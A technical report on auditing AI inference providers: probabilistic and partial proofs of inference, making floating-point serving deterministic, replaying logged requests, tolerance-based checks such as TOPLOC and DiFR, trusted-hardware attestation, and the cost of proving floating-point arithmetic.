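| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 77 hours |

These figures hold only if the provider serves the integer model and the check is exact.

If the provider proves one request in a thousand at 72 times the cost of serving it, the proofs add about 7% to the serving cost, or 9% at 94 times. The integer model then adds more to the cost than the proofs do, because Sable's engine needs about 70% more GPU time than FP8 for every reply, proved or not. At this sampling rate, a developer would gain more from a faster integer engine than from a faster prover.

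The right share of requests to prove depends on a service's traffic. If a service with a million requests a day proves one in a thousand, it produces 1,000 proofs a day, and the auditor would expect to catch a 1% substitution rate within about seven hours. Proving the same share, a service with 10,000 requests a day would produce only 10 proofs a day, and the auditor would need a month. Smaller services therefore have to prove a larger share of their traffic to get the same protection.

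The auditor must choose the sample after the answers are fixed, because otherwise the provider could use the real model for the chosen requests and a cheaper one for the rest. For example, the provider could publish a commitment to each day's log of prompts, answers and settings, and a random number from outside the company would then determine which entries it must prove.

Some customers have to compare the answers they received with the log entries, because a provider could give a customer the cheap model's answer and write the real model's answer in the log. The auditor must also count a missing proof as a failed one, or the provider could withhold the proof whenever the draw picked a substituted answer.

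Privacy is also a problem, because the auditor needs the prompt and the answer to check a proof. Customers could agree to share these or check their own proofs. The auditor could also send its own prompts, but this helps only if the provider can't tell them from ordinary traffic.

### Proving parts of a request

SLP, the system that Lim and Yong built on DeepProve's code, proves only some of the steps inside each request. The prover first runs the integer model and splits the run into chunks, with a boundary wherever a layer adds an update to the residual stream. A model with L layers has 2L + 3 chunks, so TinyLlama has 47 and Llama-2-70B has 163. The prover then commits to the values at every boundary, which Lim and Yong call sealing, and neighbouring chunks share the committed values.

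A random draw then chooses which chunks to prove. The prover must always prove the chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, so that the values in between can't belong to another request. For every chosen chunk, the prover shows that the committed weights turn the values at one boundary into the values at the next. The auditor can later demand proofs of more chunks from the same sealed run, up to all of them.

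Suppose M chunks are open to the draw, b of them are wrong, and the draw picks s. The probability that it picks at least one wrong chunk is

p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For example, with five chunks, one of them wrong, and a draw of two, there are 10 possible draws and 6 of them miss the wrong chunk. The auditor therefore catches it 40% of the time.

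For Llama-2-70B, an audit draws at random from 161 chunks, and Lim and Yong's test drew three. The chance of catching a single wrong chunk is therefore 3/161, or about 1.9%. Drawing 20 would raise it to 12.4%. If the provider repeated the same change in every request, an auditor drawing three chunks each time would need 37 independent audits for a 50% chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance.

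Detection is much more likely when more of the computation is wrong. If half of the 161 chunks were wrong, checking three at random would catch at least one about 87% of the time, and a provider that ran a different model throughout would fail almost every check. SLP therefore works well against providers that save money by using a cheaper model. It is weak against someone who changes the weights of one layer, for example to remove a safeguard, because the later layers would still process the altered values correctly and only one or two chunks would be wrong.

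Proving a few chunks takes more time than their share of the run suggests, because the prover still has to seal everything. On TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47, but the proof was 6.8% of the size of the full proof. Five of the seven chunks were chosen at random, which gives an 11% chance of catching a single wrong chunk.

For the same money, the provider could fully prove a random 22% of its requests, which would give it a 22% chance of catching any given bad answer, whatever was wrong with it. If half of the chunks were wrong, proving five random chunks would catch the bad answer about 97% of the time. Partial proofs are therefore better than full proofs of random requests at catching wholesale substitution, but worse at catching small changes.

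Lim and Yong's prototype is still slow. In its largest test, sealing a run of Llama-2-70B and proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds on a computer with 2 TB of memory and no GPU, so 160 audits would take about 56 hours. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to check. Like Sable, SLP doesn't hide the weights.

Combining requests reduces the proving time per request further, because most of the proving time for a short request goes to the weights. When Lim and Yong doubled a TinyLlama request from 8 tokens to 16, the proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They then proved 12 requests together in 181.9 seconds, 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. But all 12 requests share one draw, so if the draw misses the incorrect chunk, it misses it for all of them.

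### Why the random draw has to come from outside

Sable can safely compute its own random draws because a dishonest provider would need an enormous number of attempts to get a draw that lets it cheat undetected. With SLP's small samples, a few attempts are enough. If half of the chunks in the 70B model were wrong, the draw would miss all of them one time in eight, so the provider would need about eight attempts on average. Each attempt would take longer than the 12.5 milliseconds measured on GPT-2, but the attack would still be practical.

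The recording service that Lim and Yong call for would prevent this, but it doesn't exist yet. After the service recorded a sealed run, the auditor would send a fresh random number. The two sides could instead take the number from a public beacon, which publishes random numbers at fixed times, as long as they agree in advance which one to use. Retrying a request must not give the provider a new random number.

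The alternative is to take a much larger sample. Song's FlashProve-Next also proves random parts of each response, chosen in proportion to the computation they take. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample has at most a 1/2 chance of missing it, so k samples all miss it with probability at most 2^−k. Song wants a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts to have less than a 2^−40 chance of success. This takes at least 104 samples, and Song uses 105 in each of three pools, or 315 in total. With an outside random number, Song allows for only 2^30 attempts and accepts a 2^−20 chance of success, so 153 samples are enough.

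Those figures cover only providers that get at least half of the computation wrong. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of it on every response and always pass. Lowering that threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make nearly all of the computation wrong.

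Song's prototype is also currently slow. It takes 450 seconds of GPU time to prove samples from a response by Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also hides the weights and checks the original floating-point computation.

### Opening a path through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accepted at a peer-reviewed conference, go much further and drop the proof of each step. The provider commits to the output of every neuron (a single unit of the model) during the run. The auditor picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the provider reveals its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it and the weights on those connections. The auditor recomputes the neuron's value from those inputs and weights and compares it with the committed value. The auditor then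 repeats the check on a random neuron from those that fed into it, layer by layer, until reaching the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random. They found that when two models give different answers, their internal values often differ only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. A path from output to input goes through the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

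The provider's only extra work is hashing and looking up values, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The proofs are moderately larger than those of full proof systems.

The guarantee is also much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", which means that the auditor can detect when a provider used a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. The guarantee relies on the observation that such models also differ in their internal values, which the researchers tested on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. Their test never missed a substitution between models that behaved very differently. They also tried to forge internal values that would pass, for example by searching with gradient descent, and failed. But these are experiments, and a better forgery method might succeed.

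Small changes are even easier to hide than in SLP. If a provider altered one neuron in a layer of 4,096, and the auditor was equally likely to visit each neuron, a single path would find the change about once in 4,096 tries. Anchuri and colleagues therefore recommend the method for repeated audits and for providers that would face a penalty if caught. Each check also reveals thousands of weights, so a developer with a secret model couldn't use the method for long without hiding them.

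They also describe a variant with two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, the protocol compares their committed values to find which server is wrong, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Neither server has to produce a proof. Song objects to such schemes for closed models, because a company that keeps its weights secret has no independent second server that could run them.

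## Can floating-point production inference be made exactly repeatable?

Checking one server against another works only if honest servers give the same answer to the same request, and floating-point servers often don't. A developer who commits to the production weights and arithmetic faces the same problem, because the commitment is useful only if it determines one answer for each request.

In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times using ordinary serving and always took the top-scoring token. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

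### What makes the answers vary

When language models generate text, they almost never use the atomic add, a GPU operation in which parallel cores add their results in the order they finish. So finishing order probably isn't why outputs vary between runs, though it is a common explanation. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

Outputs vary mainly because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, keeps changing. The maths library picks a kernel that keeps the GPU's cores busy. With a large batch, one core can add all 4,096 products that make up an entry of a matrix product. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the library may split the products evenly between two cores and add the two sums at the end. The two methods round at different points, so their results can differ slightly.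 A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Cankaya examined the other causes. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply matrices, add products in small groups. On NVIDIA's A100, each group contains eight BF16 products and the running total, and the circuit drops any digits that lie too far below the largest number in the group. If the running total is 1 and each of the eight products is 2^-26, the circuit drops all eight and the total stays at 1. Adding the eight products together first would give 2^-23, which is just enough to change the total. The wiring differs between GPU generations, so the same program can give different results on an A100 and an H100.

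GPUs also approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables, whose results can be off by two units in the last digit. Software updates can change which kernel runs. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, changed the internal values of Qwen2.5-7B by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

Spreading a model over several GPUs can change the results only if it splits individual sums. Tensor parallelism can do this because it divides each matrix among GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU runs different layers and passes its output to the next, so the sums stay whole. Cankaya got identical results whether the model ran on one, two or four A100s.

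### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines removed the main cause by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the researchers used a single kernel configuration for all shapes. Attention needed more care because the server has to split long sums to run at a reasonable speed. If the current token attends to 1,000 tokens, a standard kernel might split them into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

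Making the server repeatable also slowed it down. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 62% longer than standard vLLM. Cankaya quotes a slowdown of about 20% for the whole method, but that figure is for matrix multiplication alone and understates the slowdown in this test.

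SGLang has a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that it takes 34% longer than normal serving on average. In a 50-trial test, prompts cut from the same long text got up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the repeatable mode. At the time, the mode supported only dense models on one or two GPUs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. A slowdown of 34% to 62% is not much better than that of Sable's integer engine, which needs roughly 70% more GPU time than FP8, but these modes keep the model's full accuracy.

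Later papers report very different overheads. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output forces the whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts throughput by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard kind. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote its own kernels for training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as "minimal". DeepSeek's result is the most relevant to a large provider because it covers a frontier-scale mixture-of-experts model, although it is the company's own claim.

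Another approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. CoRun does this with scheduling and padding, which fills empty places with dummy entries. It relies on the observation that most fast kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape and uses standard kernels, but does not guarantee the same answer at a different batch size. Padding wastes compute when a server has few users, but a fixed shape helps with audits because the developer can commit to the batch size in advance, along with other constants.

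Passing many tests doesn't prove that a server is repeatable in every situation. *Vosti* (2026) therefore describes a serving system with a formal proof that each request gets the same result regardless of batching, splitting long prompts into chunks, or reusing stored results. The proof depends on stated assumptions, including some about the kernels.

### Recording the batch size instead

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that providers don't need special kernels because a standard server is already deterministic, and an auditor only needs to know the conditions under which it ran. Cankaya's paper, which won a Best Paper award at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is about international agreements to restrain AI development, where one country may have to check another's computers without trusting their operators.

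The experiments used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models, with no special settings for repeatability. Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from BF16 to 4-bit integers on rented NVIDIA GPUs, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya compared repeated runs on the probabilities the model gave to tokens and, in some cases, on values from inside the model. The results matched to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size stayed the same. Results also matched across different physical cards of the same type, and between the H100 and H200.

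A few integer formats were exceptions. Qwen3-8B in one 4-bit format gave different results from run to run when vLLM used a particular kernel to convert the weights back to floating point, because that kernel contains atomic adds. Switching to another kernel fixed the problem. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results varied for a similar reason. Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6 gave identical results even with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

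According to Cankaya, a provider has to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses
- the parallel layout, both for reading prompts and for generating text
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass, which is one run of the model over the current batch

The first four rarely change while a service is running, so a developer could put them in a published commitment. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass. If the server reads some prompts while it generates text for others in the same pass, it must also log the length and status of each request. The text of the other requests doesn't matter, since changing it never changed a request's results in Cankaya's tests.

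The claim of no performance loss therefore depends on leaving the server unchanged and recording a few numbers. It applies only to the provider, since the auditor still has to repeat the computation.

Recording the batch size also does not stop a provider from running the same prompt at several sizes, sending the reply it likes best and truthfully logging the size that produced it. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by giving the same output at every batch size, but Cankaya points out that they also hide the batch size from anyone who examines the outputs. A monitor looking for unreported requests on the same GPU might therefore prefer kernels whose results depend on batch size.

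### Simulating a GPU's rounding in software

The auditor might not have the provider's type of GPU, or might not trust one, so Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit an NVIDIA GPU will produce.

The program copies the tensor cores' arithmetic step by step, dropping the same digits they drop. For exponentials and similar functions, Cankaya ran the GPU instructions on every possible input and stored the answers. The table for one exponential instruction takes 4 GB. The program also has to add numbers in the same order as the GPU's kernels. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library picks kernels in no obvious pattern, so Cankaya catalogued its choices for each matrix shape.

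Cankaya tested the simulation on Qwen3-4B. For one half of a layer, the simulated values exactly matched those from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs when the GPUs used an open kernel library. The attention half matched an A100 on all 71 million values checked for a 4,000-token sequence. A run through all 36 layers of the model also matched.

The simulation is less complete for the closed cuBLAS library. On an H100 with a 100-token sequence, 37.9% of the simulated values in one matrix product were wrong, because cuBLAS had switched to a proprietary kernel that the simulator doesn't model. The differences disappeared at 250 tokens and above. The simulator also covers only dense models on NVIDIA chips. Cankaya expects it to extend to mixture-of-experts models, since they use the same kinds of arithmetic, but has not built this.

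### Re-running logged requests

If the server is repeatable, an auditor who holds the weights can check production without a cryptographic proof. The provider logs each request's prompt, reply, sampling seed and batch sizes, along with a hash of the model's internal values at the last layer and last token. Those values depend on nearly everything the model computed before them. The auditor reruns a random sample of requests under the recorded conditions and compares the hashes. Users get the original model at full quality, and each check gives a clear match or mismatch.

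Replaying a request on the same type of GPU takes about as much computation as serving it, while a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as much. Software simulation is slower than replay, but checking only a random sample keeps the total small. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and an auditor who checks 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each day. If 0.1% of records were false, the auditor would catch at least one about 96% of the time. The arithmetic alone would need about three server processors running all day. Cankaya multiplies this by at least ten for the simulation, which gives roughly 30 processors.

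Long conversations take far more processors to check. Cankaya's heaviest case, 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, would need about 4,600 processors on the same assumptions, so the paper's summary of "tens to hundreds" fits only the lighter workloads. The estimate also leaves out the computation of attention scores between tokens, which is significant at that length.

An auditor who replays on the wrong type of GPU loses much of the benefit. Cankaya compared the effects of several changes in the provider's settings with the difference between an A100 and an H100. Switching to a different 4-bit format produced a difference 26.7 times as large as the GPU difference when the model read a prompt, and switching to a different attention kernel produced one 10.5 times as large. Changing the batch size or the tensor-parallel layout produced differences about as large as the GPU difference, so the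 auditor would have missed them.

### Checks that tolerate rounding noise

Many providers use several kinds of GPU and don't log batch sizes. Judging the text alone is then a poor way to audit them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

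Two other methods use the weights to recompute a reply and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values. For every 32 new tokens, the provider keeps the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It encodes these numbers and their positions in 258 bytes. The auditor runs the model once over the finished text, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the same numbers. In BF16, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. When the provider and the auditor used different GPUs, honest runs never had more than 20 mismatched exponents.

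Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compare the tokens themselves. Their Token-DiFR method requires the provider and the auditor to use the same random seed. Many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

z_i = score_i + T × noise_i,

where T is the temperature. The auditor recomputes the totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the auditor's own winner. Suppose two tokens have totals of 10.4 and 10.3. If the provider chose the second, the gap is only 0.1, and rounding could easily explain it. If it chose a token with a total of 6.4, the gap is 4, which is much more suspicious. For an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, so the auditor averages the gap over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

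Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values into a few numbers per token using a random projection that both sides know.

| Check | What the auditor compares | What it detected in tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The 128 largest final-layer values for every 32 tokens | A different model, a changed system prompt, BF16 in place of 32-bit | FP8 in place of BF16, text that another model wrote |
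| Token-DiFR | Tokens drawn with a shared seed | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, a stored-context cache in FP8 within about 1,000 to 5,000 | Changes smaller than the differences between honest servers |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed internal values | 4-bit weights within 2 tokens | Faulty or dishonest sampling |

A provider can exploit the gap in the TOPLOC row to save money by writing the reply with a small model, then running the promised model once over the finished text to get the right internal values. Karvonen and colleagues explain that these values show that the promised model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Activation-DiFR has the same weakness, but Token-DiFR doesn't, because the small model's tokens would often differ from the ones the seed requires.

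Token-DiFR's weakness is the noise between honest servers. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of GPU as honest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could no longer use the average gap to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped. One honest implementation of the same model differed from the reference about as much as a server that had compressed its stored context to FP8, so an auditor who accepts that implementation would also have to accept the compressed version.

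These methods suit customers who worry about routine cost-cutting, since a cheaper model leaves small traces in every reply. They are much less useful against a provider that changes only a few replies, because those replies may contain too few unusual tokens to distinguish from noise. Exact replay catches any numerical change in the requests the auditor picks.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

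Attestation avoids re-running the model. A security chip in the server records which software the server started, and outsiders check that record. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes such a design, which the company developed with the security firm Pattern Labs to protect model weights and user data.

As the server boots, a security chip called a trusted platform module measures each stage and reports a hash of the result. A separate keyserver compares this hash with the expected one and releases the decryption keys only if the two match. A small loader program can then decrypt prompts and weights and pass them to the GPU or other accelerator. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has then signed. The rest of the inference server handles only encrypted data. A separate API server also decrypts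 each prompt to tokenize it, then re-encrypts it before passing it on.

An audit could use the same mechanism. The evaluator would record the software's hash during the tests, and a customer would check that the server reports the same one. The customer wouldn't need identical outputs, because the hash identifies the software rather than the text it generates. The provider wouldn't need to change the model or produce a proof, so the overhead should be low. Cai and colleagues describe trusted hardware as having much lower overhead than cryptographic proofs, though it requires suitable chips and the provider's cooperation.

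The loader in Anthropic's design works with any model architecture and accepts any properly signed program, so its hash could stay the same after Anthropic changed the model. For an audit, the signed record would also have to cover the weights, the kernels and the sampling code. Even then, the batch size would vary, so reproducing a particular answer would require batch-invariant kernels or a log of batch sizes.

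Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and the people who control it. Someone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could sign a false record, and so could a manufacturer that kept a copy. Anthropic says not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and that for now it relies on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the software that separates virtual machines. In the basic design, Anthropic's keyserver also determines which software is trusted. The company is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers, but it describes the project as early research.

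### What a stranger still can't check

Replay works well for a model whose weights are public, because any customer with enough hardware can do it. For a closed model, the developer has to give the weights to an auditor or run the replay inside trusted hardware. Giving the weights to an auditor creates another place someone could steal them from. Trusted hardware brings back the need to trust the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator.

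The public also has to trust the auditor's result. If the auditor reports a mismatch and the developer blames a wrongly recorded batch size, nobody else can settle the dispute without the weights. A customer who receives a hash of the model's internal values can't check it either. The public and the customer would both need a cryptographic proof that covers the floating-point arithmetic, including every rounding step.

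## Can a proof cover the floating-point computation itself?

In principle, a proof can cover any program that a computer can run, including one that reproduces a GPU's rounding. But this takes a lot of work, and a single addition shows why.

### What one addition involves

BF16 stores a number as a whole number from 128 to 255, called the significand, multiplied by a power of two. For example, 1,600 is 200 × 2^3 and 150 is 150 × 2^0. To add them, the hardware goes through four steps:

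1. It compares the exponents, 3 and 0, and puts both numbers in the same units, which gives 200 × 8 = 1,600 and 150.
2. It adds them to get 1,750.
3. It counts the binary digits of the sum. There are 11, three more than BF16 can keep.
4. It divides by 2^3 and rounds. The quotient is 218.75, which becomes 219, so the stored answer is 219 × 2^3 = 1,752.

The prover must supply every intermediate value, and the verifier must be able to rule out false ones. A lookup confirms that an exponent difference of 3 means multiplying by 8. A range check confirms that the final significand lies between 128 and 255. Without it, the prover could drop one digit too many and claim 109 × 2^4 = 1,744. Further checks cover the remainder, the decision to round up, and the rule for ties.

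Other inputs need different steps. If the signs differ, the leading digits can cancel, and the result has to shift the other way. For example, 1,752 − 1,744 leaves 8, which BF16 stores as 128 × 2^-4. If one number is much smaller than the other, rounding can remove its effect, as when 1,600 + 3 rounds back to 1,600. The prover can't reveal which case applies, since that depends on hidden values. The proof therefore includes the checks for every case each time.

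*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the size of existing circuits for floating-point addition and multiplication. One 32-bit addition takes 2,456 logic gates and one 32-bit multiplication takes 8,854. In 64-bit (double) precision, the figures are 15,637 and 44,899.

Rounding also rules out the random test that makes integer proofs practical, because the test needs exact equality. A proof of the exact floating-point result therefore has to check the additions one by one.

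### An estimate for one transformer block

Yoon and colleagues estimated how long this would take for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 48 layers. Each layer multiplies by seven weight matrices, which takes about 275 million multiplications and nearly as many additions per token. For floating point, they used proof circuits that Jens Ernstberger and colleagues had developed for location privacy. For integers, they used DeepProve with 16-bit weights and activations.

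| Matrix products for one token | Floating point | Integers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 inputs, 8 outputs | 19.0 s, measured | 1.1 s, measured |
| 13,824 inputs, 8 outputs | 42.4 s, measured | 1.4 s, measured |
| All seven products at full size | 33.87 hours, estimated | 95.46 s, measured |

The times for full-size floating-point proofs are scaled up from proofs of eight output columns, because a full-size proof would have taken too long to run. One of the matrices has 5,120 output columns, 640 times as many, so its estimate is 640 × 19.0 seconds, or about 3.4 hours. Proving all 48 blocks for one token would take more than two months.

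The estimated ratio at full size is about 1,280, but it was 17 and 31 on the small products proved both ways. The estimate is higher because the two methods scale differently. When the number of columns rose from 8 to 5,120, the integer proof took about 11 times as long. The floating-point estimate assumes 640 times as long, which is a reasonable assumption because each extra column brings its own additions to check. The two measurements also used different proof software, and better floating-point circuits could narrow the gap.

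However, the estimate leaves out softmax, normalization and the activation function, so a proof of the whole block would take longer still. Memory is another obstacle, since the floating-point proofs in the small tests used 73 to 139 times as much as the integer proofs.

### Bounding the error of the awkward functions

Riasi and colleagues designed ZIP, a proof system for neural networks that run in double precision under IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point formats and rounding. They presented it at CCS, a peer-reviewed security conference. ZIP mainly reduces the work of proving activation functions such as GeLU, which is similar to SiLU. They estimate that proving one GeLU directly in double precision takes about 6.8 million constraints, the equations a proof has to satisfy. ZIP needs 5,830.

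It does this by checking the answer against an approximation. The designers replace the curve with a few polynomials, each covering part of the input range, and publish the coefficients in a table. For GeLU, the table has 70 entries. The server computes the real function in double precision and passes that value to the next layer. It then proves that its value y is close to the polynomial's value f:

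|y − f| ≤ δ·|f|.

Here δ is a fixed limit on the relative error. The prover also has to show that it used the right polynomial without revealing which one, because that choice would disclose the range containing a hidden value. ZIP checks that the coefficients all come from one polynomial, in the right order, and that the input lies in that polynomial's range. Without these checks, a dishonest prover could mix coefficients from several polynomials.

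An honest server loses no accuracy because the approximation never enters the model's computation. Riasi and colleagues tested this on a network with about 250,000 weights that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its average error was 6.15 years with the exact activation function. Computing with the polynomials instead made the error 2% to 5% larger.

A dishonest server gets more freedom. Riasi and colleagues set δ to 0.0009 for two activation functions but to 0.09 for GeLU. For an input of 2, GeLU gives about 1.95, so the check would accept anything from about 1.77 to 2.13. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prover can choose within this range. Their soundness theorem nevertheless equates an accepted output with the model's exact output, a stronger claim than the error check supports. In a language model with billions of activations per reply, a prover could use this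 freedom to change which token ranks highest. A smaller δ would reduce the risk but require more or longer polynomials.

ZIP also does little for matrix products, which make up most of a language model's computation, because it proves them with the same floating-point method that Yoon and colleagues timed. Its tests used small networks, including a miniature version of BERT and LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s.

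Double precision also doesn't match production, where servers use BF16 or 8-bit formats. The same approach could work with shorter formats, but following the standard would still not reproduce a GPU's results bit for bit. Cankaya's experiments showed that rounding differs between GPU chips. An exact proof would have to reproduce each chip's rounding and the order of every addition.

### Running the program inside a proof virtual machine

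A proof virtual machine saves developers from designing a circuit for each calculation. It runs an ordinary program and proves that it executed every instruction correctly. The instructions usually work on integers, so the program has to imitate floating-point arithmetic with many integer steps.

Yoon and colleagues measured how much work floating-point arithmetic adds to a proof in SP1, a virtual machine from Succinct Labs. They proved only the last stage of an audit that tests whether a text was in a model's training data. This stage combines the token probabilities into a decision. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the 32-bit floating-point version took 6.5 million machine cycles and 91 seconds to prove. The whole-number version took 0.33 million cycles and 33 seconds, and a proof designed for the task took 3 seconds.

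A 2026 proposal would build BF16 and 32-bit operations into a proof virtual machine over an estimated three years. The machine would no longer have to imitate these operations, but the proof would still have to account for every rounding step.

### Checking the server's own numbers

FlashProve-Next handles production arithmetic differently, by proving that the server's results are within the rounding error its kernels are allowed to make. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and its figures come from the author's own tests.

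The provider commits to the weights in the format its servers use, and to a rounding contract for each type of operation. Each contract limits how far a kernel's result may be from the exact result for the same inputs. In BF16, for example, storing a number may change it by at most 1/256 of its value.

The error limit for a sum has to depend on the size of its terms. In the example from the first section, 32-bit arithmetic gave 0 for (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 instead of 1, an error of 100%. But each of the two additions may introduce an error of up to about 12 (2^-24 times the sum of the terms' sizes), so the contract would allow a total error of up to about 24. Song shows that any limit set as a fixed percentage of the result would reject some honest computations for this reason.

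While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. After the reply, the prover commits to this record, and a random draw selects blocks of computation to check. For each selected block, the proof uses the recorded inputs to compute a reference result in whole numbers and an error limit. The recorded output must differ from the reference result by no more than that limit.

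This takes far less work than following each addition, because a block with thousands of additions per output needs only one comparison per output. The reference is an exact product, so the prover can again use the random test. Computing the error limit requires a second product, in which every weight is replaced by its absolute value. Song therefore has the provider commit to a second matrix of these absolute values, which doubles the storage for the encoded weights used in proofs.

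Each check starts from the numbers the server used, including any rounding errors from earlier blocks, so the limits stay at the scale of one operation. When Song tried to check whole layers at once, the limits became so wide that the check was meaningless.

The proof similarly recomputes the scores for a selected position and accepts any token that rounding could have led the server to choose under the committed sampling rule. With scores in BF16, this leaves a provider considerable room to choose between close tokens. Song therefore requires 32-bit scores, which by Song's estimates shrink that room by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 at a temperature of 1.

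### Why one half leads to 105 samples

If at least half of the computation is outside the limits, Song's 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most

(1/2)^105 = 2^-105.

This would be far more than necessary if the provider had only one try, but a provider that computes the draw itself can keep redrawing without running the model again. With 40 samples, a provider testing a billion draws a second would need about 18 minutes on average to find one that missed everything.

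Song therefore allows for 2^64 attempts over the whole life of the service. A provider that tested a trillion draws a second would take about seven months to make that many. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most the number of attempts multiplied by the chance for each:

2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41.

Song's limit on the failure probability of the entire protocol is 2^-40. With 104 samples, the sampling alone would reach that limit, and other parts of the proof can also fail with small probability.

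Song applies this calculation separately to three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation that generates the reply, and the reply's tokens. With a single pool, a provider could hide a bad reply behind a long prompt. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, generating the reply takes about 5% of the computation, so the provider could use a cheaper model for the whole reply and remain far below one half.

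The threshold can be lower, but the number of samples then rises:

| Share of bad computation or tokens that the proof must catch | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving work compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Bad computation or altered tokens can still pass if they stay below the threshold, by default just under half of a pool, and Song lists this as a limit of the design. Most such replies would fail on a single draw, because one bad sample is enough for rejection. If 10% of the computation were bad, 105 samples would miss it about once in 64,000 draws. But a provider that can draw samples privately could easily make 64,000 attempts, so an outside random number helps here too. A provider can also save some computation while staying within the rounding limits,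 and more samples would not catch that.

### Do honest servers stay within the limits?

A rounding contract is useful only if honest kernels satisfy it and kernels that use less compute don't. Song ran five models on an RTX 6000D GPU, including two mixture-of-experts models in FP8 and the 4-bit MXFP4 format. None of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic or 1.96 million results from normalization and other operations fell outside its limit.

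These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often an honest provider would fail. If the blocks were independent, 1.85 million passes would put the failure rate below about 1.6 per million with 95% confidence. A proof that sampled 210 blocks of computation could still fail about once in 3,000 replies, while Song aims for less than one in a million. Song relies instead on an argument that any kernel meeting its contract will always pass.

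An earlier test on two small models showed how a kernel can break its contract. By default, PyTorch, the software that runs many AI models, lets the GPU keep some partial sums in BF16, but Song's contract assumed 32 bits. In Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, 2,268 of 3,024 checked results from two matrix products fell outside their limits while the model processed prompts, by a factor of up to 31. An honest provider using the default setting would have failed the check. Turning the setting off fixed the problem, but a provider would have to look for similar mismatches on every new chip and after every software update.

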